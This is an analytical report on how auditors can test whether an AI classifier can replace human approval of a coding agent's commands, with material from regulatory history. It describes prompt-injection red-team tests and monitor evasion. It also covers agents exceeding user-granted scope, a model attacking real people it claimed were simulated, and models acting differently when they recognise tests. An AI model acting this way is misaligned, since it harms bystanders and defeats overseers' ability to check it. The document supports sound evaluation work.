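where 806 is the number of disagreements and 794 is 800 minus 6. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from 72.7 to 78.1. The classifier did far better than these testers, and it would pass against them even with a margin of zero. Keeping the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more commands.

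The result changes if the baseline is a careful reviewer. Suppose the reviewer would catch 95% of these commands and the margin is 5 points, so the classifier has to catch more than 90%. It caught 89%, with an interval from about 87.1% to 90.9%. The classifier does not pass, because the lower end is below 90%. The data also don't prove that it is worse by more than the margin, because the upper end is above 90%. To pass on 1,053 commands, it would have had to block 966, 29 more than it did.

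This calculation treats the reviewers' 95% catch rate as exact. If that rate came from a test in which they caught 190 of 200 commands, the classifier's shortfall could be from about 2 to 10 points, so the classifier would be clearly worse than the reviewers.

An auditor can also use the calculation to find the human catch rate below which the classifier would pass. With a 5-point margin, that rate is about 92% of these commands, so the auditor can check whether human reviewers catch more than that without measuring their exact catch rate.

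### How far to trust the result

The testers had less reason to be careful than engineers at work. They were not using their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and may have concentrated on the coding task.

Real engineers are not always careful either. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did. These self-reports can't establish causation, but they are a reason to doubt that having something at stake is enough to make people careful. People also seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of its permission requests. Most permission requests are harmless,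 so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, approvers might do better if a company showed them fewer and more informative requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study provides little evidence about whether people improve after catching one. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used, which is a bigger problem for the statistics. If there were 1,053, the intervals above are about right. If there were only 20, and the classifier gave much the same answer each time a command appeared, its results are closer to 20 independent trials than to 1,053, and the interval around its 89% would be roughly 14 points either way.

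The study also leaves out false alarms on the same tasks, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic has separate evidence that its classifier rarely blocks harmless work, but a fair test would give both safeguards a mix of harmless and dangerous commands and report how often each one blocks the harmless ones and misses the dangerous ones.

Anthropic tested its own product just as it was making that product the default. It chose the commands, the setting and the kind of tester, and each choice could have helped the classifier. An auditor should ask for the commands and the individual results, and ideally have someone else repeat the test.

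Despite these weaknesses, the classifier is very probably better than approval as most people perform it, at least for clearly dangerous commands. Even if real engineers caught four times as many commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%, far below the classifier. In the browser game described earlier, people knew they were looking for threats and caught about two thirds of them. The weaknesses matter much more for the comparison with careful approval, which remains open because nobody has measured careful engineers on these commands.

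### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant a score of at least 7 out of 10. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

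These figures concern actual harm, but they are weak evidence that auto mode caused the difference, for three reasons.

First, the percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems had already flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 sessions in each mode and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions is 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions is 72. Auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. To rule this out, an auditor would need to know how many sessions there were in each mode and how many of them the systems flagged.

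Second, users choose their mode. Anthropic describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, who goes back to checking by hand for sessions that involve live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer mentioned earlier also does this for some work. If many people do, the manual group contains more of the sessions in which serious harm is possible, and manual approval looks worse than it is. The bias could also go the other way. In auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, so a session may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong.

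Third, the grader may make the same mistakes as the classifier. The classifier's misses mostly came from assuming consent that the user had not given. If the grading model does the same, it will mark some of those misses as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. People could check this by grading a random sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Anthropic does not report how many sessions it graded, so nobody else can calculate a confidence interval for the difference. A better design would randomly assign the mode for work where either mode is acceptable, then count cases of serious harm in all sessions or a random sample of them.

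### The earlier test on 52 real actions

Unlike the staged commands, many real ones are not clearly dangerous. For an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions from its own employees' sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate could be close to the 11% in the later study or nearly three times as high.

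This set cannot provide a human baseline. Anthropic included an action if an employee had refused it or if someone had flagged it afterwards. Some actions are therefore in the set because a person caught them, which would make human approval look good, while dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing.

The classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by the same company's employees. An engineer whose agent takes 300 such actions a day would see about one false alarm a day. The agent usually tries another way, so the disruption is small.

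A safeguard's miss rate and false-alarm rate trade off against each other. Anthropic's classifier has two stages: a quick check that leans towards blocking, and slower reasoning about whatever the quick check flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A company could therefore submit a strict setting to the auditor and later switch to a more convenient one. The auditor should record the setting and measure both error rates at that setting.

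### An independent test with 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate for auto mode, 81%. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 routine tasks in running software systems. The requests made the user's aim clear but deliberately did not fully specify what the agent was allowed to change. The researchers then compared 253 of the agent's actions with an answer key. The 95% interval for the miss rate was 73.8% to 87.4%, so chance cannot explain the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%.

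Part of the explanation is that 36.8% of the 253 actions were of a kind the classifier does not review. Counting these makes sense if the auditor is judging the whole arrangement, because a human approver might have seen them. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those outside the permitted scope and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the scope of the user's permission. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in newer versions of three coding agents. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke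 a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and presented the same recorded actions again, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. These drops are also good evidence of test sensitivity, meaning that the cases can separate good decisions from bad ones once the checker has the necessary information.

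The various results for Claude Code's auto mode are therefore consistent with one another:

| Cases | Misses | False alarms | Did people judge the same cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands, clearly dangerous (Anthropic) | 11% | Not reported | Yes, and they missed 86% |
| 52 real actions that went too far (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4%, on 10,000 other actions | No |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions the classifier reviewed (Ji and colleagues) | 70% | 32% | No |
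| The same tasks, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% | No |
| The newer version's recorded actions, with the rules stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 2% | No |

The figures from Yang and colleagues for Claude Code come from only 24 forbidden actions, and the classifier's decisions on them varied. In three rounds under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24. An auditor should run each case several times and report the variation.

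Yang and colleagues also found that a low miss rate can mislead. When they replaced Claude Code's checking model with a stronger one, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

This evidence doesn't show that the classifier is worse than human approval, because nobody asked people to judge the ambiguous tasks. But it suggests an advantage people may have. An engineer who asks for old files to be deleted probably knows whose files they meant, even if they never wrote it down, while the classifier has only what was written. Anthropic's study could not reveal this advantage, because its planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester had meant.

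For the software company's coding agent, the auditor should therefore use real requests from the company's engineers as test cases, including vague ones, and have whoever wrote each request judge the agent's actions. If the classifier does badly on the vague requests, the company could write standing rules about what the agent may change. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But those rules came directly from the answer key, and a company writing its own will leave some out.

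## Testing against attackers and against models that recognise tests

A fixed set of test cases can make a weak substitute look as good as the safeguard it replaces. Someone who wants the coding agent to leak a customer list will try another approach when one fails. The developer also tunes its classifier on the cases it knows, so the classifier's score on them tends to rise faster than its protection against other attacks. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

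Test results can depend heavily on how testers write the cases. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute tested a monitor, a model that reviews an agent's actions and flags harmful ones, on invented records of agents causing harm. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Two honest developers could therefore report miss rates more than 100 times apart for the same monitor. The institute says nobody has solved the problem of showing that invented attacks resemble the harm agents would do in real use.

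Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. An auditor should therefore ask first for tests on cases the developer has never seen, and then for attackers to put equal effort into breaking both safeguards. The auditor should next ask for a test of the whole deployed system, and then for a check on whether the substitute fails on the same cases as the safeguards around it.

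### Cases the developer has never seen

A held-out case is one the developer has not seen and so cannot tune its safeguard to. Anthropic had outsiders prepare such cases before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks it had kept back.

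Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for the held-out attacks, but it reports that the retested classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If it originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks too, or 120 out of 1,000, it would now catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880. That leaves 78 misses, or about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The new misses are a reason to rerun old cases after every repair, including those the classifier used to catch.

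Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. No human approvers judged the same attacks, so the pilot shows that the classifier improved, but not that it is as good as a person.

Held-out cases also become less reliable as they are reused. Suppose a company submits ten versions of its classifier, each of which truly misses 10% of dangerous commands, and the auditor reports a score for each on the same 200 cases. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will show a miss rate of about 7% by luck alone. The auditor should either limit the number of attempts or keep a fresh set of cases for the final decision.

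### What 720 failed attacks show

Anthropic also commissioned another outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test how well auto mode resists instructions that attackers plant in web pages and files. It wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%, if all the runs are independent. But ten runs of the same scenario have a lot in common. If only the scenarios are independent, there are 72 trials and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%. For cases in between, a standard correction gives the effective number of trials as

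*N* = 720 / (1 + 9*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If *r* is 0.5, *N* is about 131 and the bound is about 2.3%. Since no attack succeeded, the results contain no information about *r*, and a cautious auditor would quote 4%.

Even that bound is weak evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with all permission checks switched off. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time without the classifier. The test was more sensitive with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because attacks on it succeeded more often: 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. If OpenAI's model also faced 720 attempts in each mode, the reviewer cut the successes from 137 to 42.

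A tester can assess the classifier itself by showing it the actions a deceived agent would take, even if the current agent is hard to deceive. The tester should also develop the attacks against the current product, because real attackers can practise on whatever version is on sale. The attacks in Trajectory Labs' test were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Equal effort against both safeguards

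If testers spend two weeks trying to break the classifier and an afternoon on human approval, approval will look stronger than it is. A company that wants its substitute to pass has a reason to have testers spend less time on the substitute. The auditor should set the same testing budget for both safeguards and report it with the results.

One way to measure an attacker's effort is in expert time. UK AISI found that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. When a model generates the attacks, the auditor should also fix how much computing power that model may use. UK AISI has found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear in tests, and the same presumably applies to agents that look for weaknesses.

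Using the same attacks on both safeguards isn't enough, because an attack that someone developed against one may be poorly suited to the other. Suppose that testers develop 100 attacks against the approvers and another 100 against the classifier, then try all 200 on both. These numbers are invented:

| | Approvers miss | Classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks developed against the approvers | 40 | 10 |
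| 100 attacks developed against the classifier | 15 | 35 |

The classifier looks four times as good in the first row and less than half as good in the second. An attacker who knows which safeguard the company uses will prepare for that one, so the fairest comparison is 40 misses against 35.

Tests with equal budgets may still overstate the classifier's effectiveness. Anyone can buy a copy of a commercial coding agent and practise on it in private, but practising on one company's engineers unnoticed is much harder. If the list of threats includes patient outsiders, the auditor could allow many more attempts against the classifier and explain why.

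Both safeguards should also get an equal chance to improve. Anthropic repaired its classifier after seeing Apollo's attacks. If the baseline is approval as the rule intends it, the approvers should get similar help, such as training on the attacks they missed or a clearer display of what each command does.

### The system as deployed

In the independent test by Ji and colleagues, more than a third of the agent's actions were of a kind that Claude Code's classifier doesn't review and so couldn't block. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests checks that would reveal such gaps. An assessor can send test traffic through the live system to see whether the monitors detect it, ask what share of agent activity is exempt from review, and find out whether alerts reach someone who can act on them.

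monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, similarly treat coverage and detection as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. The separation matters because the losses multiply. Suppose that a company proposes a monitor that alerts staff instead of blocking commands. It covers 90% of the agent's sessions, detects 95% of the dangerous commands in them, and staff respond in time to 80% of its alerts. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, the arrangement stops 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 68% of them. A test of the monitor alone would have reported 95%.

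The full system can also do better than its parts. Trajectory Labs connected the agents to a browser through its own software, so its test left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A test of the software company's system should include those handovers, because after a handover the result depends on how carefully the engineer reads the prompt.

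### Whether the layers fail together

Most companies have more than one safeguard around an agent, and their combined protection depends on whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of dangerous commands. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, the first layer lets through 100. If the second fails independently, it misses 10 of those, so 1% of the commands get past both. If it fails on exactly the same commands, all 100 get through, or 10%. In general,

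P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

A substitute can therefore match the prescribed control and still make the system less safe. Suppose the software company already has a monitor that misses 10% of dangerous commands. Its approvers also miss 10%, but for unrelated reasons such as tiredness, so 10 in 1,000 dangerous commands get past both. The company then replaces the approvers with a classifier that also misses 10%. If the classifier and the monitor use the same underlying model, the monitor might miss half of what the classifier misses. Then 50 in 1,000 would get past both, five times as many as before.

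People and classifiers don't fail independently either. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, about 100 of the dangerous commands would have got past both if their failures were independent, and 110 did. The difference is small, but these commands were clearly dangerous, and it could be larger for subtle ones.

Layers can fail together when the agent's mistaken reasoning misleads the monitor. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. The model had described them as simulated. In the technical report on the case, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often justified this belief with evidence that didn't support it. They also cite Anthropic's analysis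 of a similar incident, in which one of the company's monitors would probably not have raised an alarm because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

Claude Code's classifier avoids this weakness because it doesn't see the agent's explanations, but actions alone may be getting harder to judge. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's latest tests, recent models told to leave a simulated sandbox got past an action-only monitor much more often than earlier models did. Written reasoning may also become less useful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. UK AISI concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor,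 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

The auditor can measure shared failures without much extra work by giving the test commands the classifier missed to each of the other layers. If the monitor misses 10% of commands overall but 40% of those the classifier missed, the company can't count it as an independent second check.

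### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias results in either direction. The model may behave unusually well if it suspects its conduct is being tested, or it may do things it would avoid in the real world if it believes its surroundings are simulated and expects no harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often eight models tried to attack someone outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32% of runs. But in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

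Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 300. The newer Claude models were also far more likely to consider that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack either, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might well attack where there are fewer.

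Auditors cannot reliably tell how often a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's results for two Claude models. When the institute asked them after an interaction, Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting less often than Opus 4.5 did, at 2.3% against 11.0%.

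Reading a model's internal states may eventually help auditors tell when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to put a particular symbol in its answers when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity, using three families of methods. None worked reliably, even though the model was responding to fairly obvious cues.

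It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, so auditors have no standard correction to apply. Donnelly and colleagues describe work by Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that adding or removing models' reasoning about being tested changed how often they acted covertly. But when Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open models, the effect on their answers was small at most. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

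Auditors can avoid much of the problem when comparing two safeguards by having both judge the same recorded commands. The agent's suspicion that it is being tested then can't affect the result. A classifier may still recognise the test, since it is a model too, and human approvers may read more carefully if they know about it. Scattering the staged commands through ordinary sessions makes them harder for either to spot.

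The agent's own behaviour still matters for estimating how often it will propose dangerous commands. The auditor can have it do the same tasks twice, once in an obvious test environment and once in a copy of the company's real one. If it proposes dangerous commands in 1% of tasks in the test environment and 4% in the copy, 4% is the better estimate, and the true figure could be higher if the agent recognised the copy as a test. Making a convincing copy is difficult. UK AISI reports that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

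Asking the agent what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. Given all 16, it usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said this when real people were involved. If the coding agent proposes a dangerous command and says this is only a test, the auditor should still count the command as dangerous.

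## How weaker substitutes come to be accepted

An auditor can test a substitute properly and still approve a weaker safeguard. Small losses can add up over several approvals, and the product that passed the test may differ from the one in use. Regulators of medical devices, buildings and cars have accepted less protection than they intended, usually despite visible warning signs.

### Small losses that add up

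Suppose the coding agent's human approvers catch 90% of dangerous commands, and the customer accepts a loss of up to 5 percentage points. The company replaces the approvers with a classifier that catches 85%. Later it switches to a cheaper classifier, and the auditor compares it with the first classifier instead of the approvers. If the company switches again in the same way, and each classifier is 5 points worse than the last, the third catches only 75%. Misses have risen from 10% to 25%, although nobody approved a loss of more than 5 points.

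The number of permitted misses also grows with each replacement when the margin is a ratio. If each classifier may miss 1.25 times as many commands as the one before, the third replacement may miss 1.25³ times as many as the original, or almost twice as many.

A proper non-inferiority test slows this down, because a substitute close to the margin usually fails. With 565 commands for each safeguard and a 5-point margin, a classifier that is truly 4 points worse than a 90% baseline passes only about 7% of the time. If the auditor only checks that its measured score is no more than 5 points lower, it passes about 70% of the time. But if a company submits ten different classifiers that are all 4 points worse, the chance that at least one passes the proper test is slightly above 50%.

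Drug researchers call this drift "bio-creep". Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated long series of trials and found it rare, except when the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. That finding is less reassuring for agents than for drugs, because a classifier's catch rate can change whenever the company updates the agent and as attackers learn.

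The simplest remedy is to compare every new classifier with the original 90%. The total loss then stays within 5 points however often the company changes its classifier. The comparison is only possible if someone keeps the original test commands and the approvers' decisions on them, because after a few years the company may have no approvers left to test.

### Medical devices with long family trees

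US law allowed chains of this kind for medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell most moderate-risk devices once the FDA agrees that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate originally had to date from before 1976. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) explains that a 1990 law let manufacturers use newer devices as predicates too, including ones that had themselves entered the market through 510(k).

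The chains also started with pre-1976 devices that neither the FDA nor its advisory panels had individually assessed for safety and effectiveness. Each later device could therefore be as safe as its predicate without anyone having established how safe the first one was.

Metal-on-metal hips, which have a metal ball and a metal socket, reached the market through this procedure. UCSF (2013), the home university of one of the procedure's critics, explains that claims of equivalence let these implants avoid clinical trials. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) traced one problematic model back through 95 devices. According to *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012), more than 500,000 US patients received metal-on-metal hips, and one type had a failure rate of nearly 50% after six years.

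Registries, which record how long implants last, showed the problem sooner than the approval files did. *Minimum 5-Year Follow-up of Articular Surface Replacement Acetabular Components* describes a hip system that surgeons implanted in an estimated 93,000 cases. The Australian registry found that 6.4% of those paired with one common stem had failed within three years, more than twice the usual upper limit of about 1% a year. The manufacturer recalled the system worldwide in August 2010.

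A reviewer can also look at the predicate's own record. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) studied devices that had the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that had the same type of recall. Devices based on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later as devices based on matched predicates without one. A University of Minnesota study of more than 35,000 devices used a different measure and found a smaller difference. Devices that cited three or more predicates under recall were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none.

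RAPS (2023), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported the objection that a sound product can be recalled because of unforeseen circumstances or a later change. Some types of device are also riskier than others, and matching may not fully remove that difference. The studies therefore don't prove that bad predicates cause bad devices. But a recall is still a good reason for an auditor to look more closely, even without proof of causation.

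High approval rates are a weaker sign that reviewers are accepting worse substitutes. The Institute of Medicine cites figures showing that, from 2005 to 2007, the FDA found devices with new technology equivalent in 99.5% of its rulings. But the figure leaves out applications that never reached a ruling, which may include some of the weakest ones, withdrawn by their manufacturers.

In 2016 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to seek full approval, which requires evidence about the device itself. In 2023 draft guidance, it also advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls. The Institute of Medicine had wanted to go further and replace the whole procedure. But it saw no public-health crisis, and thought years of clinical use gave at least some confidence in the older devices.

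### Whether the EU Code stops the drift

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) has a rule for comparing whole AI models that deals with this problem better than 510(k) did. Appendix 2 lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model on a particular risk. The developer then doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk.

A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible error, although the developer may disregard small capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference, for instance in the model's tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. Where information is uncertain, the developer must leave a wide enough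 safety margin.

The conditions for reference models protect against drift. A new reference must have been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office. Suppose model A meets these conditions, and the developer skips the outside evaluation of model B because B resembles A. B has not completed the full assessment, so the developer can't use it as the reference for model C and must either compare C with A or assess C fully.

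The stricter reading seems better, although a developer might reply that B completed everything the Code required of it. The reason is that Appendix 2 describes the exemptions as parts of the full process that the developer still has to complete if B loses its status.

The first model in the chain may never have had the full assessment, because a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can be a reference without it, much like the pre-1976 devices. The developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but it may have no such grounds because nobody looked for them. This exemption should matter less with time, since a new model that outscores an old one on the relevant benchmarks will rarely qualify as similar to it.

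If a reference turns out to be unsafe and loses its status, Appendix 2 gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or carry out the assessments it skipped. Such a duty would have mattered for medical devices, since 104 of the recalled devices in the study had served as predicates for 265 later ones. However, six months is a long time for a widely used model, and Appendix 2 does not require the developer to restrict the model in the meantime. The developer still has a general duty to monitor its models, which might lead it to act sooner.

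Appendix 2 should therefore prevent drift across a series of models if the AI Office adopts the stricter reading, but an auditor of the coding agent can't simply copy its approach. In the full assessment, a developer has to judge whether the risk is acceptable regardless of any other model, whereas an auditor running an equivalence test only compares two safeguards. A classifier that has passed a thorough equivalence test can still be 5 points worse than the approvers, so the auditor needs to keep comparing substitutes with the original baseline.

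### Paper assessments in place of tests

Testing every combination of products is expensive, so companies often ask an expert to predict from earlier tests how a new combination would perform. This can be reasonable, but it goes wrong when the earlier tests covered something else or the product failed them.

British builders relied on such predictions, called desktop studies, for the outer walls of tall buildings. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, a public inquiry examined how manufacturers had tested and sold the materials involved. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) explains that the official guidance offered two main routes for walls above 18 metres. Builders could use insulation that barely burns, or show that the complete wall met set criteria in a large fire test. A pass applied only to the wall that the laboratory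 had tested.

A third route appeared in 2014, when NHBC, the country's largest private building-control body, heard from a consultancy that other inspectors accepted desktop studies. One of its surveyors drafted guidance the same afternoon, although he had never seen such a study for an outer wall. An industry group published it with little change. The guidance did not specify what test data a study needed or how to do one, and it was vague about who was competent to do it. The inquiry accepted that a desktop study can show compliance, but only if it rests on enough accurate test evidence.

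In March 2014 the manufacturer Kingspan tested a wall containing a trial version of its K15 insulation, which differed from the version on sale. Flames rose above the top of the test rig, and the wall did not meet the criteria. The laboratory, BRE, refused to issue a report classifying the wall as a pass, but gave Kingspan a report describing the test. According to Construction Management's *Grenfell*, the inquiry's lawyers counted 29 desktop studies that relied on this report. None of these studies, three of which were by BRE itself, mentioned that the wall had failed.

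An assessor who asked for the classification report could have discovered the failure, because no report existed. Asking which version of K15 was in the wall might have revealed the other problem.

Certificates can also hide weak evidence. In 2009 a council surveyor in Herefordshire assessed Kingspan's K15 insulation for a national certificate. The county had no buildings above 18 metres, and he had told the certifying organisation that the work was outside his experience. Someone there told him he could rely on an existing certificate from another body. He copied its list of fire tests without reading the reports and certified K15 as suitable for tall buildings. The existing certificate was based on a 2005 test of a version that Kingspan no longer made. Inspectors who saw both certificates may have thought they had two independent opinions, but both depended on the same old test and on what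 Kingspan chose to disclose.

These failures did not by themselves cause the Grenfell fire. The building contained little K15, and the fire spread so fast mainly because of the plastic core in the outer panels. *Written Closing Submissions on behalf of the National House Building Council* adds that nobody consulted NHBC's guidance or the industry group's when choosing the tower's cladding. NHBC has an interest in saying so, but the lesson about desktop studies doesn't depend on this one building.

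An official review in 2018 recommended using fewer desktop studies but did not recommend banning them. The government then restricted them in its guidance and banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings above 18 metres.

The equivalent for the coding agent would be a letter in which a consultant argues that last year's test results still apply, even though the company has since replaced the model behind the agent and given it access to email. The auditor should get the original results from whoever ran the test, check which versions the results cover and whether the classifier passed, and rerun some of the cases on the current system.

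### Vague objectives and weak checking

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that mostly stated the results buildings had to achieve. Outer walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, but builders could choose how. May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes how thousands of new homes then leaked and rotted, and blames weak accountability throughout the system. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of about NZ$11.3 billion.

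The objective was sensible, but an inspector couldn't check it on the day of approval. A new wall looks the same whether or not it will let in water five years later. Councils and private certifiers approved designs without good evidence that the buildings would stay dry, and by the time the damage appeared, some of the building companies no longer existed.

Several protections also disappeared at about the same time. Many of the homes had little or no roof overhang to keep rain off the walls. Their plaster-like cladding often had no gap behind it to drain water, and builders had begun to use untreated timber, which rots more easily. A house with only one of these weaknesses might have survived a small crack in the cladding, but when a house had all of them, the water that got in stayed there and destroyed the frame.

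An auditor who judges each change separately could easily miss the danger the changes create together. This could happen if a software company replaced its approvers with a classifier one year, loosened the agent's sandbox the next and then stopped reviewing the agent's logs. The auditor should ask what else has changed since the last approval, and which other safeguards the company relied on when it argued that each change was safe.

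New Zealand also had a warning from abroad, because Vancouver had a similar wave of leaking apartment buildings in the 1990s. New Zealand eventually made its rules more specific and its checks stricter. A 2004 law introduced licences for builders and accreditation for the bodies that approve building work. New guidance called for a drained gap behind the cladding on riskier designs, and treated timber came back into use.

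### Performing for the test

A precise objective brings a different danger, because a company can design its product to pass the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as how the car was moving. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

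*The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) traces the problem to how performance standards work in general. Regulators have to check performance with a test, and a predictable test gives companies a reason to do well only on that test. US regulators had already caught truck engine manufacturers doing something similar in the 1990s.

Comparing emissions in the laboratory with emissions on the road was enough to expose the gap. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars they had driven with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The European Union has since added on-road tests to its approval process for new car models.

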